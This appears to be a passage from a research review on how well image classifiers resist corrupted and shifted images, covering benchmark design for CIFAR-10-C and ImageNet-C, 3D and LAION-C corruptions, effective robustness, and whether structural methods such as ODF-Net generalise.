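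Corruptions used for tuning have to come from different families than those used for testing, because training on one corruption can also improve accuracy on similar ones. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained each ResNet-18 network on a single corruption, using five broad classes from ImageNet. Under Gaussian noise, an ordinary network kept 81% of its clean accuracy, while one trained on speckle noise kept 97%. Under defocus blur, an ordinary network kept 61%, while one trained on glass blur kept 96%. The benchmark's four extra validation corruptions include speckle noise and Gaussian blur, so tuning on them is nearly the same as tuning on the test corruptions.

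A workable split for CIFAR-10 would use the existing benchmarks in different roles:

| Role | Corruptions | Photographs | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | All 19 in CIFAR-10-C | Set aside from the training set | As often as needed |
| Test | Brown noise, checkerboard, chromatic aberration, inverse sparkles, lines, pinch and twirl, ripple, sparkles | CIFAR-10 test set | Once, after fixing the design |
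| Separate report | Blue noise sample, circular motion blur | CIFAR-10 test set | Once, outside the main average |

The last two corruptions are too close to impulse noise and motion blur to count as unfamiliar. The photographs used for tuning must also be separate from those used for testing, because the released CIFAR-10-C files contain the test photographs. Siedel and colleagues did better by tuning their method on a fifth of the training images, but they point out that the generator of their artificial images had been trained on the whole training set, including that fifth. The artificial images therefore resembled the validation photographs, which inflated validation accuracy.

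The split would work only for a while, because CIFAR-10-C̄ has been public since 2021 and is no longer a held-out test for anyone who uses its scores to choose a design.

### Larger photographs and scene geometry

Results on ImageNet-C show whether a gain on CIFAR-10-C holds on larger images, but the two benchmarks use nearly the same corruptions. Structural methods have had mixed results on ImageNet-C so far.

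Wang and colleagues are more optimistic in their survey of corruption robustness. They conclude from published ImageNet-C results that architectural and training-strategy methods are currently the most effective, although they also say that such methods have few benchmark results. Part of their ranking mixes two kinds of score. They list Zhang's blur before downsampling with an mCE of 58.1 among methods whose mCE is normalised by AlexNet's errors, but 58.1% is its plain average error. Its normalised mCE is 73.4, which is worse than AugMix's 68.4. Another leading method in the ranking, the smoothing penalty by Saikia and colleagues, builds on AugMix, so its result does not come from clean training.

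A different criticism of these benchmarks is that their corruptions ignore the scene. ImageNet-C spreads the same fog over near and distant objects, and blurs both equally when it imitates a moving camera. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, designed 20 corruptions, most of which use the depth or three-dimensional shape of the scene. Their fog follows the standard optical model:

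$$
I(x)=R(x)\,e^{-\beta d(x)}+A\,\big(1-e^{-\beta d(x)}\big)
$$

$R(x)$ is the clean image at pixel $x$, $d(x)$ is the distance to the camera, $\beta$ sets the thickness of the fog and $A$ is the colour of the light the fog scatters. Other corruptions keep only the near or far part of a scene in focus, add a camera flash or hide one object behind another.

This kind of fog would be an interesting test for ODF-Net, which divides each edge map by its average over the whole image. Suppose half the edges in a picture are near, with $\beta d=0.5$, and half are far, with $\beta d=2$, and that they were equally strong in clear air. The near edges keep 61% of their strength and the far ones 14%. Dividing by the average then makes the near edges 1.6 times as strong as in the clean picture's normalised maps and the far ones about 0.4 times as strong. A single division corrects an even loss of contrast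 but not one that varies with depth. Dividing by a local average would come closer. (This follows from the two sets of equations, and isn't an experiment that either group reports.)

Kar and colleagues report that methods meant to improve robustness, including some with diverse augmentation, lose much of their performance on these corruptions. Their main experiments estimate depth and surface angles instead of classifying objects, so the result doesn't carry over directly to classification. To apply the corruptions to ordinary photographs, such as those in ImageNet, they estimated depth with another network. A depth estimate from a 32×32-pixel image would probably be poor.

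Wang and colleagues tested many published ImageNet networks on all three kinds of corruption. Their results include two pairs of networks with similar clean accuracy but different architectures. CoAtNet combines convolutions with attention. All figures except clean accuracy are normalised mCE, where lower is better.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | 3D corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
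| ResNet-50 | 80.1 | 68.0 | 68.7 | 61.7 |
| CoAtNet-0 | 78.9 | 61.0 | 58.6 | 67.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 81.9 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 54.0 |
| CoAtNet-1 | 81.7 | 54.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

In both pairs, CoAtNet's lead over the ResNet grows on the dissimilar corruptions, but CoAtNet does worse than the ResNet on the 3D ones. The networks probably differ in training as well as architecture, so these results don't isolate the effect of structure. They do show that an advantage on one new set of corruptions doesn't guarantee an advantage on another.

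### Do the gains reach natural photographs?

All of these tests use software to damage existing images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examines whether robustness to artificial damage predicts robustness to natural differences between sets of photographs. It evaluates 204 ImageNet models on test sets including ImageNetV2, which was newly collected for the same classes, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied scenes.

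Almost every model does worse on such photographs, and more accurate models do better on them. To separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, Taori and colleagues define *effective robustness* as

$$
\rho(f)=\operatorname{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\operatorname{acc}_1(f)\big)
$$

Here $\operatorname{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $\operatorname{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new one, and $\beta$ is the accuracy on the new set expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. They estimated $\beta$ from 78 models with no special robustness training. They also require a method to raise $\operatorname{acc}_2$ itself, because a method can have positive $\rho$ and still be worse than its baseline on both sets.

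Measuring effective robustness would also help with the dispute over AKOrN's small accuracy drop. This means comparing AKOrN's corruption accuracy with that of ordinary networks whose clean accuracy is about 89%, rather than comparing its drop with that of a network whose clean accuracy is 94%. It requires training enough ordinary CIFAR-10 networks to estimate how corruption accuracy varies with clean accuracy.

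Among ImageNet models with a robustness method or extra training data, robustness to image corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24) and had almost no correlation with it on ObjectNet (−0.01). The correlations were higher on two sets of video frames (0.61 and 0.52), possibly because video frames often contain motion blur and compression. Training on more data was the only approach that improved robustness on several of the natural-image datasets, and its gains were small and inconsistent.

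In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from the web and found that every kind of method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. Augmentation improved results on ImageNet-R too, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. AugMix lowered error on that set from 63.9% to 58.9%, and adding DeepAugment lowered it to 53.2%. DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through an image-processing network whose internal workings have been disturbed.

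The two groups disagree less than it seems. Taori and colleagues also tested the combination of AugMix and DeepAugment on ImageNet-R and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points. The main difference is in the photographs, because real blur resembles artificial blur, whereas ImageNetV2 has no particular kind of damage for a corruption-robust network to resist. Mintun and colleagues also argue that robustness should carry over when the natural change resembles the artificial one. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure the distances that would test it.

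Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues also tested a structural change by adding attention modules to a ResNet. This improved results on ImageNet-C and on the blurry photographs. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, error fell only from 63.9% to 63.2%, slightly less than on ordinary photographs of the same classes. On clothing photographs with changes in size, viewpoint and occlusion, the average score rose from 55.1 to 55.3. Diverse augmentation did better on the renditions, but it also improved the clothing score little beyond what its higher accuracy on ordinary photographs would predict.

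If smoothing improves a model's accuracy on the blurred images in CIFAR-10-C, it might also help with real blurry photographs. The improvement is much weaker evidence that the model will do better on drawings, unusual viewpoints or a new collection of ordinary photographs.

### When the training set already contains the corruptions

Even ImageNet-C may no longer test the largest current models on unfamiliar corruptions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that web-scale training sets already contain noisy, blurred and heavily compressed images, so a model may do well because its training data included similar damage. They designed six deliberately strange distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, covering it with stickers, or changing the brightness of alternate squares in a grid.

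Li and colleagues tested 58 models on 16 broad classes. Most did much worse on the new images than on ImageNet-C, and the scores were more spread out. A distortion may be hard because it destroys the picture rather than because it is unfamiliar, so they also trained one large model on the distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 25% to 67% on stickers, so evidently enough of the picture remains. The features of the new images were also further from those of web images than the features of ImageNet-C were. In a laboratory test with 19 people, the best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions.

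When a network starts from random weights and trains only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, researchers know exactly what its training data contained. This makes small benchmarks useful for testing structural changes, even though the networks are far from the state of the art. With a model trained on web images, it would be much harder to attribute a gain on blur to the same structural change.

Two of the LAION-C distortions would also make good tests for small networks if adapted to 32 pixels. The brightness grid tests adjustment to *local* lighting, so it could distinguish local normalisation from ODF-Net's single division. The mosaic replaces local texture and edges but keeps the coarse arrangement of colours. A low-pass filter might well do better on it than a network built around edges, which would weaken the claim that edge filters capture an object's overall shape.

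### Where structural methods have been tested

The table collects results beyond CIFAR-10-C for the structural changes described above, including those from earlier experiments.

| Structural change | Other test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ODF-Net | CIFAR-100-C | Accuracy +2.3 and +6.2 |
| Early-vision front end | Corrupted Tiny ImageNet | Accuracy +4.0 |
| Dynamic sparse training | Corrupted Tiny ImageNet, ImageNet-C | Accuracy up to +1.1, and +0.2 |
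| Blur before downsampling | ImageNet-C | Error −2.5 |
| Filter penalty | ImageNet-C | Error −2.5 or better on one network, +2.4 on another |
| ASAP | ImageNet-C | Accuracy +10.0, with a differently trained baseline |
| ResNeSt-50 | ImageNet-C̄ | Larger lead over ResNet-50 than on ImageNet-C |
| CoAtNet | ImageNet-C̄, 3D corruptions | Larger lead on the first, deficit on the second |
| Attention modules | Real blurry photographs, ImageNet-R, clothing | Helps on blur, little or no benefit on the others |

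Taori and colleagues also tested several of Zhang's networks, which blur before downsampling, on natural photographs. They found that robustness methods in general rarely helped on these photographs, and that finding gives no reason to expect Zhang's networks to be an exception.

Most of the structural changes in the table that have results on dissimilar corruptions or natural photographs are forms of attention. The designs closest to the smoothing question have results mainly on the usual corruptions, at various image sizes. The same is true of the 2026 work on ODF-Net and OPL.

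Anyone who still has the trained ODF-Net and baseline networks could easily fill the gap for CIFAR-10 by running both on CIFAR-10-C̄ without further training. They could also add a third network with a low-pass filter. The first results to look at would be those for brown noise and chromatic aberration. ODF-Net's structural stream averages the colour channels before detecting edges, so it receives doubled outlines when aberration shifts the channels apart. Testing on the new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected for the CIFAR-10 classes would show whether the design helps on images that have not been deliberately corrupted.
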